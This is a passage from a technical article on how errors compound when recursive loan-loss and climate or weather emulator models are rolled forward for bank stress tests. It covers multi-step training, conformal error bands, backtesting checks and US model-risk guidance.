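sum over t, and over k from 1 to h, of w_k × (y_(t+k) − ŷ_(t+k))²

where w_k is the weight on errors k quarters ahead. The prediction k quarters ahead contains powers of β up to β^k.

When a one-step model is missing history, a multi-step loss can reduce the persistent error at long horizons, but with a larger one-step error. In the earlier example where the state left out last quarter's losses, one-step training gave β = 0.67. With unlimited data and equal weights on one to nine quarters, a multi-step loss gives about 0.83. Nine quarters after a one-point deviation, the model then projects 0.19 points instead of 0.03, against a true average of 0.23. But it projects 0.83 points for the first quarter, where 0.67 would be right. The multi-step loss also raises L in this example, so it doesn't necessarily damp the model.

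Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how complete the state is. *Learning with Imperfect Models* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared one-step and direct training for linear systems, and *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to multi-step losses. If the state contains everything relevant, one-step training makes the best use of a large but finite dataset, followed by multi-step losses and then direct forecasts. Like direct forecasts, multi-step losses have the drawback that outcomes are noisier at longer horizons.

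If the state is incomplete or measured with noise, the order reverses once there is enough data. In one of the paper's examples, shocks eventually fade by 10% per step, but the modeller sees only one of two variables. One-step training then gives a coefficient of 0.99 instead of 0.9, so shocks fade far too slowly in a long rollout.

Both rankings held in Somalwar and colleagues' simulations of five-step forecasts, averaged over 2,500 datasets, and in a nonlinear system with 300 observations. A bank's model almost certainly omits part of the state, which favours multi-step training, but the bank also has a short data history. For a single variable with no outside inputs, the methods become closer in efficiency as persistence approaches 1, so a bank with persistent losses may give up little precision by using multi-step training.

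The modeller can choose the weights w_k. In *Multi-timestep models for model-based reinforcement learning*, Benechehab, Paolo and colleagues (2023) tried several patterns and found that exponentially decaying weights significantly improved long-horizon accuracy.

Multi-step losses are harder to minimise than one-step losses. Venkatraman (2017) points out that the loss can have several local minima even for a linear model, because repeatedly applying the model raises its coefficients to powers. For neural networks, gradients must pass back through the whole rollout and can vanish or explode. Decision trees have no gradients, so forests can't be trained this way.

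In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) train a separate function for each horizon. This is direct forecasting, so no prediction is fed back into the model. In their bound on total reward over nine steps, the errors of a one-step model have a combined weight of 36. With separate functions the combined weight is 8, but it applies to errors in predictions several steps ahead, which may be larger.

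The experiments used three simulated tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft. When the agents looked up to eight steps ahead, the agent with separate functions did at least as well as the one-step agent on every task, averaged over 100 runs. Its predictions were also more accurate at longer horizons. But these agents could generate as much experience as they needed, so the experiments avoided the main disadvantage of direct forecasts for a bank, which has limited data.

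### Training on the model's own outputs

Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, introduced a method called Data as Demonstrator, which adds the model's own mistakes to its training data:

1. Train a one-step model on pairs of true consecutive states.
2. Roll it out along each training series.
3. Pair each predicted state with the true state one step later, and add these pairs to the data.
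4. Retrain, repeat, and keep the version with the lowest error on validation series.

Suppose a portfolio's loss rate was 0.60% in one quarter and 0.70% in the next, but the rollout predicted 0.80% for the earlier quarter. The method adds a training pair with 0.80% as the input and 0.70% as the correct output. Because this only adds rows to the dataset, the method works with forests. A later version for controlled systems reuses the recorded controls during each rollout, as a bank would reuse historical unemployment.

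Venkatraman reports reductions in multi-step error compared with ordinary training, measured on a held-out tenth of the series. The kernel regression fits smooth curves.

| Series | Kernel regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated pendulum | 44.7% | Not reported |
| Simulated cart and pole | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Simulated helicopter | 42.8% | 0.3% |
| Video of a flag | 16.7% | 66.0% |
| Video of a beach | 20.0% | 75.8% |
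| Video of a fireplace | 12.3% | 6.2% |

The gains are often large but vary a lot, and the helicopter results show how much they can depend on the learner. The theory guarantees only that one of the successive models will do well. It also assumes new series at every round, but in practice the method reuses the same ones.

For a bank, the bigger problem is that the added pairs aren't true observations. If β is 0.85, a portfolio that actually had losses of 0.80% would lose 0.17 percentage points more in the next quarter than one at 0.60%, but the added pair assigns both the same outcome. Such pairs can teach the model to undo its own errors, which reduces drift but also makes the model less sensitive to the state. They wouldn't harm a linear model that was already correct, because its rollout would differ from history only through unpredictable shocks. But a model that needs correcting may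 also learn to undo genuine increases in losses.

### Noise and limits on sensitivity

A simpler way to prepare a model for imperfect inputs is to add random noise to the state during training and leave the target unchanged. In a linear regression with plenty of data, the effect is

fitted β = true β × V/(V + s²)

where V is the variance of the loss rate that the other inputs don't explain, and s² is the variance of the added noise. If the noise has half the standard deviation of that unexplained part, β falls from 0.85 to 0.68. The amplification factor after nine quarters falls from 5.1 to 3.0. But the model now has the wrong slope, so its one-step error rises, and the rollout improves only if the lower amplification outweighs this.

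*The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (Herz, Pals and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same shrinkage occurs when the data are already noisy and the modeller treats them as exact. Charge-offs that fall just before or after the end of a quarter could introduce such noise, so a bank's fitted β may be too low even before anyone deliberately adds noise.

A modeller can also limit the Lipschitz constant directly. In the loan-loss equation, this means capping β. In a neural network, it can mean penalising large Jacobians during training or using spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer's weights can stretch the distance between two inputs. A cap doesn't change a model whose slopes are already below it, and it can prevent implausibly steep slopes outside the training data. But if the true slope is above the cap, the cap reduces Γ at the expense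 of a larger ε.

### Known constraints

Some relationships don't have to be learned. A bank's loan balance follows an accounting identity:

closing balance = opening balance + new lending − repayments − charge-offs

If the model predicts the flows and the modeller calculates the balance from them, the accounts will add up in every quarter. The modeller can also keep default probabilities between 0 and 1 and make the transition probabilities from each loan state add up to 1. These constraints remove only the part of the one-step error that violates them. For example, the accounts still add up when the predicted charge-offs are far too low.

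Published tests of such constraints in bank models seem scarce, but climate modelling offers an example. NeuralGCM is an *emulator*, a fast learned substitute for a conventional climate model, that combines the equations of fluid flow with a neural network for small-scale processes. Its developers provide a correction that holds average surface pressure fixed at each step.

Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*, found that one version of NeuralGCM broke down after about four months in their initial runs. The pressure correction alone did not prevent this. The model failed because its neural network amplified winds in the upper atmosphere. Under human supervision, language-model agents traced the problem to six columns of weights that update those winds.

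Halving those weights kept the winds under control for a year, while three random changes of the same size failed within 110 days. Setting the weights to zero also failed, so more damping isn't always safer. With the halved weights but no pressure correction, pressure still drifted upwards. With both the halved weights and the correction, six runs stayed within broad physical limits for 20 years, although Pantiukhin and colleagues chose those limits after the runs. Without the halved weights, none of six runs stayed within the limits for more than four years.

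The accounting identity is similar to the pressure correction. It can stop a balance from drifting, but it can't stop a loss equation from amplifying its own errors.

One of the edited runs also developed a persistently cold polar region. That run never broke down, but its five-year temperature error was about twice that of the others.

### Stable rollouts can still be wrong

Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, ran eight weather models for two years. They recorded when extreme values began to grow exponentially and when each model lost the normal seasonal cycle. The results for temperature near the ground were as follows.

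| Model | Days until blow-up | Days until seasons are lost |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, SFNO, DLESyM | More than 730 | More than 730 |
| Pangu-Weather | More than 730 | 126 |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 |
| AIFS | 268 | 516 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 |

Pangu-Weather's values never diverged, but they settled into a global state that no longer changed, which a test for divergence alone would have missed. Lehmann and colleagues think this is probably because Pangu-Weather doesn't receive the date as an input.

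Small versions of Aurora and SFNO also stopped reproducing the seasons when Lehmann and colleagues retrained them without *skip connections*, links that carry information past some of a network's layers. The failure appeared after as little as 8 days for Aurora and 78 for SFNO. Removing the connections raised the one-step validation error by only about 11% for Aurora and 5% for SFNO, so the failure was hard to predict from that error.

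Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023), in *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, trace instability to networks' difficulty in learning fine detail, which lets small-scale errors spread to larger scales. They call this cause universal, though they concede that GraphCast's instability may have another cause. They think energy constraints and training with adversarial noise can only delay instability.

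The most stable models were very good at removing errors from their inputs. Aurora produced realistic weather even when Lehmann and colleagues started it from a picture of a cat. When they gave it January weather with a June date, its forecast moved to June conditions within days. Losing information about the starting state is mostly harmless in a long weather simulation, because real weather also loses it within weeks. But a shock may affect a bank's losses for years, and a loss model that discarded its starting state as quickly would project a damaged portfolio returning to normal far too soon.

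Stability also doesn't guarantee the right response to a prescribed change. Pantiukhin and colleagues cite a comparison in which climate emulators reproduced many features of the past climate, but some underestimated historical warming. When researchers raised sea-surface temperatures uniformly, some models even produced cooling over land. That experiment is close to a stress test, since researchers prescribe the change in one variable and observe how the rest of the system responds.

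### Training objectives that suppress growth

A training objective can damp a model even when nobody has asked for stability. Herz and colleagues studied models that predict a range of outcomes several steps ahead. If the predicted distribution is normal with variance v, a standard score to minimise is

½ log v + (error)²/(2v)

The first term penalises a wide predicted range, and the second penalises outcomes that fall far outside it. In the loan-loss equation, the variance after k quarters is σ²(1 + β² + … + β^(2(k−1))), so lowering β reduces the first term. With a correct linear model and normally distributed noise, the second term offsets this and training still finds the true β. In chaotic systems, the usual linear approximation can overstate how far outcomes spread. Training can then improve the score by making the model amplify small differences less than the real system does.

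Herz and colleagues showed this on a noisy, 20-variable version of Lorenz 96. They started every method from the same networks, which already understated the growth rate (the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents), and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

| Training objective | Error in growth rate |
|---|---|
| Starting networks | 2.77 |
| Score the whole rollout | 4.87 |
| Correct the state after each observation, then score the next step | 0.81 |

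The error of 4.87 essentially equals the true growth rate, because the trained models no longer amplified differences in any direction. Some of these models could compensate by learning more random noise. A bank's model could similarly represent a self-reinforcing crisis as random shocks, so that its range of outcomes looked reasonable but its average projection was too mild.

The 0.81 came from the proposed method, KAFFEE. It uses a Kalman filter, which moves the predicted state towards each new observation before the next step, so uncertainty doesn't build up over a long unobserved stretch. KAFFEE doesn't always help. On the simpler Lorenz-63 system, the starting model was already accurate, and adjusting only its noise worked better than retraining the whole model.

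### A crisis that feeds on itself

In a severe crisis, losses can cause more losses. Defaults lead to forced sales, which lower the value of other borrowers' collateral, and banks may cut lending to firms that would otherwise have survived. The true persistence of losses could then temporarily exceed 1, though the growth must eventually stop.

Suppose the true β is 1.02 over a nine-quarter test, but the modeller has fitted 0.8. Unemployment is constant, and a shock raises the quarterly loss rate 0.50 percentage points above what would otherwise have been a steady level. The extra losses, in percentage points, are as follows.

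| Quarters after the shock | True, β = 1.02 | Projected, β = 0.8 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Nine-quarter total | 4.97 | 1.73 | 3.24 |

The model projects only about a third of the extra losses. On the loans in the Fed's 2026 test, the shortfall would be about $290 billion.

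An error bound calculated from the calm years would understate the error under stress. If loss rates in those years stay within 0.10 points of normal, the wrong slope adds at most 0.022 points to the one-step error. With L = 0.8, the amplification factor after nine quarters is 4.3, so the bound is about 0.10 points. The actual error in quarter nine is more than five times that, because the one-step error grows with the size of the shock.

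Several of the methods could produce this mistake. Capping β at 0.8 would do so directly, as would adding noise with about half the standard deviation of the unexplained part of the loss rate. A multi-step squared-error loss is less likely to cause it, provided the data include a self-reinforcing crisis. In this example, the squared error from using β = 0.8 is about 23 times as large at nine quarters as at one, so the loss would push β upwards.

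If the data contain no such crisis, none of these methods can add one. Multi-step losses reuse the same history, Data as Demonstrator takes all its training targets from it, and added noise only perturbs it. Constraints rule out impossible outcomes, but persistence values of 1.02 and 0.8 are both possible, so constraints can't determine which is correct. Somalwar and colleagues' results can't either, because their theory assumes that the true system is stable.

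A low β isn't always a mistake in a stress test. The scenario path already sets unemployment and house prices, so it includes any feedback that works through them, and a model that adds the same feedback through β could count it twice. If the true value were 0.8 and the modeller used 1.02, the projection would overstate losses by the same 3.24 points. A bank that can't tell from its data which value is right can at least run both and report the difference in capital.

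## Error bands, checks and grounds for withholding a projection

A bank can't observe the error of a stress projection, but it can measure the errors of similar past rollouts and use them to put a band around the new projection. *Conformal prediction* sets the width so that the band has a known chance of containing the outcome. It works with any model, even one that is wrong. But the past errors have to resemble the future one, and in a severe recession they may not.

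### A band from past misses

The past misses come from *calibration windows*, stretches of data that the modeller holds out when fitting the model. Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, set out the standard recipe. For the loan-loss equation it becomes:

1. Fit the one-step model on the early part of the data.
2. Pick B later windows of nine quarters each. In each window, start from the true loss rate and roll the model forward along the unemployment path that actually occurred.
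3. Record the size of the miss in the nine-quarter total.
4. Sort the B misses and put an infinite value at the end of the list. For a band with coverage 1 − α, take the value in position (B + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. Add this value to the new projection, and subtract it, to get the ends of the band.

Suppose the misses in nine windows are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1 and 2.4 percentage points, and the new projection is a total loss of 7.3%. For 80% coverage, the eighth-smallest miss sets the band at 7.3% ± 1.1 points. For 90% coverage, the largest miss sets it at 7.3% ± 2.4 points. Those 2.4 points come from a single window and equal about $220 billion on the loans in the Fed's test.

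The recipe works if the nine past misses and the future one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally likely. The future miss then has a one-in-ten chance of being the largest, so the largest past miss covers it 90% of the time.

With too few windows, the error band is infinite. With eight, for example, the position for 90% coverage is 8.1, which rounds up to 9, and the ninth value is infinite. A finite band needs at least (1 − α)/α windows, which is 4 for 80% coverage, 9 for 90% and 19 for 95%. Nineteen non-overlapping nine-quarter windows require almost 43 years of data, in addition to the data used to fit the model.

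The bank also mustn't use the windows to build or choose the model. If it tries twenty models and keeps the one with the smallest misses in these windows, those misses are no longer a fair sample of the model's future misses. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, where each stage of a decision depends on earlier calibration results. It proves that using fresh data at every stage preserves the guarantee, and in a simulated inventory problem coverage was 81.98% against a target of 81.82%. A bank with eleven windows has too few to set aside fresh ones for many stages.

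What an error band covers depends on which forecast errors the bank records. *SAGA* (2026) describes a step-by-step forecaster whose bands have guaranteed coverage for each year separately, while their coverage of the lifetime total is only an empirical finding. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) scales the error at each horizon by its usual size, then combines the errors into one score so that one band covers the whole path. A bank that cares about the nine-quarter total can score the error in that total, as above.

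*Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) points out that a two-sided band has no separate guarantee for either tail. A 90% band could miss one time in ten, with every miss on the side of higher losses. A bank can avoid this by sorting the signed misses (actual minus projected losses) and calculating only an upper limit.

### Giving more weight to similar windows

Most calibration windows come from ordinary years. Wang and colleagues therefore give each window a weight meant to reflect how relevant it is to the stress scenario. For each month or quarter of the window they calculate

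likelihood of the scenario's value ÷ likelihood of the value that occurred

where both likelihoods come from a model of the economy and depend on conditions in the window just before. The window's weight, w, is the product of these ratios. If one window's ratio is twice another's in each of nine quarters, its weight ends up 512 times as large, so one window can easily decide the band.

Two numbers describe the cost. The *effective sample size* is

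(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

which equals B when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one window dominates. The *extrapolation penalty* is

R = W ÷ (sum of the weights + W)

where W is an upper limit on the weights. Wang and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α − R, minus an allowance for dependence between windows.

In the example, suppose the window with the 2.4-point miss covers the 2008 crisis and has a weight of 2, while the other eight windows have weights of 0.1 each. The effective sample size falls from 9 to 1.9. With W = 2, R is 0.42, so a nominal 90% band is guaranteed only 48% coverage, even before the allowance for dependence.

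These weights can favour a window just because something unusual happened in it. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026) describes the standard method, in which the weight of a past case is its likelihood under the new conditions divided by its likelihood under the old ones. A prescribed scenario is a single path, so every historical path has a likelihood of zero under the new conditions. Wang and colleagues instead compare the likelihoods of two different paths under the old conditions, which is not equivalent. Suppose two windows have the same starting conditions and normally distributed changes in unemployment. If unemployment moves as expected in one and falls by two standard deviations in the other, the second gets 7.4 times the weight after one step, although it moved away from the recession scenario.

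The proof avoids this difficulty by assuming, among other conditions, that the reweighted past errors approximate the errors under the stress scenario, but a bank would want to find out more or less whether that is true.

### The coverage experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the weighted bands on 5,000 simulated borrowers, with about four calibration windows and stress paths of one, two and three standard deviations. They repeated each setting 100 times and counted how often the band contained the true average loss. They don't state their target coverage, but their calculations imply 95%.

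| Severity | Coverage at 1 month | At 6 months | At 12 months | 95% minus R | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 79% | 57% | 62% | 66% | 4.0 |
| Moderate | 74% | 53% | 54% | 61% | 3.0 |
| Severe | 72% | 50% | 54% | 56% | 2.1 |

In Wang and colleagues' proposition, the expression 1 − α − 1/(B + 1) = 75% is part of a lower bound. Coverage should be at least 75%, minus the allowance for dependence, and eight of these nine results are below 75%. Wang and colleagues say that the results are consistent with 75% as a theoretical upper bound, which can't be right because the other result is 79%.

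That proposition covers unweighted bands, so the fairer comparison is with 95% minus R. All three one-month results are above that level and all six longer-horizon results are below it. With 100 repetitions, any one shortfall could be due to chance. The allowance for dependence could also explain the shortfalls. With four windows, it is ten times a measure of the dependence left between windows, so a measure of just 0.01 would take off ten percentage points. The experiment therefore doesn't disprove the guarantee, but a guarantee with an unknown deduction that could be this large is of little use to a bank.

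The 95% target was unreachable because four windows allow no finite band above the 80% level. The unweighted rule would have returned an infinite band, which covers every outcome. The weighted rule always returns a finite band because it counts the extra weight W as already covered. Oancea explains that this weight belongs at infinity because it stands for the future miss, whose size is not yet known. Misplacing it lowers coverage by roughly 1/(B + 1), which is negligible with 1,000 windows but 20 percentage points with four.

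When the weights are roughly equal, the weighted rule picks the largest of the four misses, which covers a fifth miss 80% of the time. Coverage for mild stress at one month is 79%, so most of the shortfall from 95% comes from having only four windows. The further drop to between 50% and 62% at longer horizons needs another explanation, probably dependence.

### When to withhold the band

Wang and colleagues recommend labelling a projection as a scenario simulation rather than a calibrated prediction when R is above 0.5 or the effective sample size is below 5. Every severity in the experiment meets the second condition, which was almost inevitable because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of windows. Given the coverage, withholding all the bands would have been the right decision. But because the rule would have released none of them, the experiment provides no evidence that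 released bands are reliable.

The thresholds look too lenient. At R = 0.5, a nominal 95% band guarantees 45% coverage at best. An effective sample size of 5 is also too small for a 90% band, which needs nine windows even when all are weighted equally.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with actual US unemployment from 2000 to 2023. The effective sample size fell from 29 under mild stress to 19 under severe stress, so the rule would have released these bands. They report that coverage stayed high because the calibration data include the 2008 crisis and the pandemic, which widened the bands, but they give no coverage figures. The 288 months contain only 24 separate twelve-month windows, so at that horizon the windows must overlap, and an effective sample size of 29 overstates the independent evidence.

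A more basic weakness is that the effective sample size only compares the windows with one another. If all of them are equally unlike the scenario, they get equal weights and count in full. A bank whose data contain no recession could have an effective sample size of 20 even though none of its windows are relevant. R has the same weakness if the bank sets W to the largest weight it finds.

Wang and colleagues say that the large one-step error ε correctly triggered the decision to withhold the projection in the pandemic test. But the rule doesn't use ε, and they don't report R or the effective sample size for that test. A bank in early 2020 would have found out that ε was large only after the losses arrived.

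### Bands that work on average

A band can have the right coverage overall and still cover too few outcomes under stress. Han and Lin (2026), in *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage*, forecast the next day's trading range, the gap between the highest and lowest price, for 11 exchange-traded funds and 50 US stocks from 2012 to 2025. They set 90% bands using the latest 250 forecast errors and adjusted them after each forecast, depending on whether the outcome fell inside the band. They called a day stressed if the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, had closed at 30 or higher the day before.

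| Days | Funds | Stocks |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,520 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| The 156 stressed days | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| All others | 90.7% | 90.6% |

Only 4% of days were stressed, so the failure barely affects the average. The size of the difference between stressed and other days is uncertain (the 95% interval for the funds is 4 to 28 percentage points), but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

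The bands failed because the latest 250 errors mostly came from calm markets. When Han and Lin also kept all the older errors from stressed days, coverage on stressed days rose to 90.1% for the funds and 90.9% for the stocks, and the bands became about 60% wider. A version that kept only a sample of the old stress errors, to limit storage, reached 85% and 86%. Adding the same number of old errors from any period barely helped, with coverage of 77% and 79%. The improvement therefore came from keeping errors from earlier stress, and it was largest in the first days after stress returned.

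A bank should therefore keep its projection errors from 2008, however old they are. Giving recent errors more weight reduces the influence of the 2008 errors. Oancea shows that if each older error counts a fixed fraction less, the effective sample size stops growing. With a 10% discount per quarter, it never exceeds 19. Even if a bank keeps its 2008 errors, it has less evidence about stress than Han and Lin, whose data had 13 separate entries into stress, because the 2008 crisis provides only one or two separate nine-quarter windows.

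Oancea compared seven methods on 48 economic and financial series, including the inflation surge of 2021 to 2023. The method with the narrowest 90% bands had coverage below its target on 20 series and below 80% on five. Oancea's own method gave wider bands, and its coverage never fell below 80%. It weights past errors by their age and by how closely the conditions at the time resemble current ones, and it also adjusts the band after each outcome. Oancea found that the weighting accounts for only a small part of the method's reliability, so most of it presumably comes from the adjustment. This limits the method's use in stress testing, where a bank could copy the weighting but has no outcomes to adjust to. Oancea also notes that even when outcomes are available, the adjustment controls only average coverage, so long runs of misses can still occur.

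*When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (Cai, Haugh and Li, 2026) makes the same point about one-day scenarios for option portfolios, where a method with the right average coverage can still fail in extreme scenarios. It recommends a backtest that anyone running scenarios could use, which is to go back one day, run the scenario that actually occurred, and compare the projected gain or loss with the real one. A trading desk can run this test every trading day, or about 250 times a year. A bank can run the same test by feeding its model the historical unemployment path, but it gets a non-overlapping nine-quarter result less than once every two years.

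### Calibrating one step and chaining the result

One-step misses are much more plentiful than nine-quarter ones. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues use this by calibrating a single step and then applying the amplification factor. If q is the conformal limit for one-step misses with coverage 1 − α, and the model has Lipschitz constant L, then with a probability of at least 1 − kα the errors in the first k steps all satisfy

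error after j steps ≤ q × Γ_j

If no one-step error exceeds q, the bound follows from the recursion for rollout error. The chance that any of the k one-step errors exceeds q is at most kα, so the bound holds with probability at least 1 − kα. Because q includes the unpredictable part of each outcome, the band applies to the outcome itself, not just its average.

In a five-step test on a simulated rotating system, a band that kept its one-step width quickly lost coverage, while the chained band's coverage stayed above the guaranteed level. The chained band was also much narrower than a band calibrated on the largest error along each path.

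A 90% band over nine quarters requires an α of about 1.1% per quarter, and therefore 89 one-step misses. A bank with 100 quarters of data would have almost nothing left to train on. The band may also be very wide, because the bound allows for every miss being as large as q, the largest of the 89, and having the same sign. If q is 0.15 points and L is 0.85, the limit is 0.77 points in quarter nine and about 4.6 points for the nine-quarter total.

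A more serious obstacle is that the calibration data must be independent draws from the system's long-run behaviour, and the rollout must start there too. But a prescribed recession departs from that behaviour. The method also needs a finite L, which rules out forests.

*Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting* (2026) uses a simpler method for step-by-step forecasts of market volatility. It measures how far past outcomes fell outside the model's recursive bands and widens the new band accordingly. This measures the compounding directly, but a bank again has few past windows to measure it in.

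### Scores for model fit

A stress scenario has no outcomes to test a model against, so the model may be judged by a substitute measure. In *Forward-Looking Stress Testing Under Macro Scenarios*, Vadrevu (2026) uses the *log marginal likelihood*, which measures how probable a model makes the data it was fitted to, with an allowance for complexity. Vadrevu generated paths for seven stock indices under three invented crises, in which the indices fall by 20% to 45% over 252 trading days, then fitted a model to each path and rated all 21 fits as stable.

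The score can reveal a numerical breakdown, but it can't show that the projection is right, because the data are the author's own paths. A model could fit those paths perfectly without providing any evidence of how markets would behave in a war.

Vadrevu's results are open to doubt because the estimated risk is lower under stress than in normal conditions. The stressed value-at-risk, a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, is between 2.10% and 2.22%, compared with 2.575% normally using the same method. The normal figure is an average over several periods, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the difference still needs an explanation. The stressed figures are probably low because each path combines a steady decline with random movements from ordinary history. A 45% fall spread over 252 days is only about 0.2% a day, so daily volatility hardly increases. Vadrevu nevertheless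 describes the figures as conservative. Checking whether the stressed risk was higher than the normal risk would have been more informative than all 21 fit scores.

### Checking the loan-loss model

Several easy checks can show that a stress projection is inaccurate, though no single check can establish that it is accurate. Most of the checks below are on a list that Wang and colleagues recommend. As an example, the loan-loss equation with β = 0.85 and an effect of 0.03 points per point of unemployment projects total losses of 7.3% under the 2026 scenario. Unemployment never exceeded 7.5% in its data.

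1. *Backtest by horizon.* Start rollouts at many past dates, fit each model only on earlier data, and record the signed misses at every horizon as well as for the total. List the recessions separately. If the largest one-step miss is 0.05 points, the miss in quarter nine can't exceed 0.26. Results close to that mean that the one-step misses keep pointing the same way, while results below 0.1 mean that they mostly cancel. The backtest can't distinguish models that differ only above 7.5% unemployment.

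2. *Perturb the state.* Raise the starting loss rate by 0.10 points and rerun the scenario. The projection for quarter nine should rise by 0.023 points. Repeat this from the peak of the scenario and with a change of 0.50 points, because a curved model may react differently there. If the gap grows along the path, small errors will too. But a model with β = 0.8 would pass even in a crisis where the true value was 1.02.

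3. *Compare the average rollout with a Monte Carlo one.* For this straight-line equation the two should agree, apart from simulation noise, and a difference would point to a programming mistake. For a curved model the difference estimates the Jensen gap. The comparison can't reveal a wrong function or a kind of shock that hasn't happened yet.

4. *Compare with a direct forecast.* Fit a separate model for the nine-quarter total and give it the same scenario. If the two differ by much more than they did in backtests, one of them is handling the scenario badly, though the comparison doesn't show which. Agreement is weak evidence if both models are forests trained on the same calm years.

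5. *Measure the distance from the training data.* If unemployment rises in equal steps to 10% in quarter seven, it passes 7.5% in quarter four, so six of the nine quarters are outside the data. Also check combinations: scale each variable by its usual variation, find the past quarter closest to each projected one, loss rate included, and compare that distance with the usual distance between past quarters. With all 28 scenario variables everything will look far away, so use only those that affect losses. A short distance doesn't help if the relationship itself changes, as it did in 2020.

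Wang and colleagues would also drop any input that the recession would change, such as a borrower's credit score, unless the bank projects that input too. Holding the score at today's value can hide part of the damage, and the five checks might not catch this.

The distance check shows that unemployment stays within the data for only the first three quarters. A bank that has seen unemployment rise this fast before could reasonably calibrate an error band on three-quarter windows, but it should not state any coverage from quarter four onwards.

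The bank can't withhold the projection, because the stress test requires one. But it can report how the total depends on the effect of unemployment above 7.5%, which the data leave uncertain. The total is 6.6% instead of 7.3% if unemployment has no further effect above that level, and 8.0% if the effect doubles. The bank should state that this range has no probability attached.

Confounding is a separate source of uncertainty. A credit squeeze, for example, can raise both unemployment and loan losses, so the historical link between them may not be the effect of unemployment. Wang and colleagues add an allowance for confounding, and in one of their simulations the true effect lay outside the calibration band but within that allowance.

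### What supervisors ask for

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the US guidance from 2011. The Fed issued it jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and the OCC announced it to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so it is relevant to all 32 banks in the 2026 stress test.

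Several of the Federal Reserve's recommendations match the checks above. It suggests testing models on data from outside the sample and from later periods, and comparing alternative assumptions and methods. Validation should include *outcomes analysis*, which compares a model's output with what happened, and monitoring should continue while the model is in use. Independent experts with enough standing to force changes should challenge the model. If a bank uses a model beyond its original purpose, it should consider extra analysis of the new use and its limits. That applies when a bank runs a model built for ordinary forecasting through a severe recession.

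The guidance is general, though, and doesn't mention feeding predictions back into a model, errors that grow with the horizon, or the coverage of error bands. It also sets no threshold for withholding a result. A bank could follow it with a good one-step backtest and never examine a nine-quarter rollout. The guidance isn't binding, and the agencies state that they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

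The April principles cover statistical models and most machine learning but exclude generative AI and AI agents. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for examiners, mainly for the excluded systems, and confirmed that the April principles still apply to the rest. They clearly cover a regression, a random forest or an ordinary neural network used for loan losses. It is less clear whether they cover a large pretrained forecasting model such as Chronos-2.

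Banks want similar evidence from the Fed. In a footnote to a February 2026 letter on the Fed's stress-test models, SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, and five other industry groups asked for the validation and backtesting material behind the models (SIFMA, 2026).
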